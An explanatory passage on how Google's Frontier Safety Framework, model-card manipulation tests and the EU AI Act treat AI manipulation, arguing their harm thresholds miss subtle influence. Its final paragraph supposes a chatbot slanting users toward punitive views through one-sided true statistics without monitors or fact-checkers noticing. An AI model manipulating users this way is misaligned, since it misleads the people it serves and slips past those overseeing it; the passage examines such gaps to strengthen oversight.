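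Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google has not quantified "substantially". The threshold concerns large-scale misuse, so it would not cover an unintended slant or a habit of flattering users. For some other risks, including biological weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of capability that could lead to significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation.

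Google has nevertheless published more test results than its threshold requires. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of the manipulation tests in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the document released with the model. They cover claims about behaviour and differences between countries that a pass-or-fail result would not show. But because they had no follow-up survey or neutral control group, they can't show how much lasting influence the model has.

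Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. These rules give regulators a reason to act on serious cases, but they might not cover a failed attempt at manipulation, even if the AI lied throughout, or a successful one that left each person only slightly misinformed.

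A popular chatbot could make its users 2 points more punitive on average by mentioning true but one-sided crime statistics whenever they ask about the news. People monitoring for influence operations would find no campaign, and fact-checkers would find no false claims. The shift would not reach Google's threshold, because nobody would have misused the model. A European regulator would struggle to show significant harm to anyone in particular. A randomised trial with a control group, a neutral prompt and a follow-up could detect the shift, but none of these rules clearly requires such a trial.
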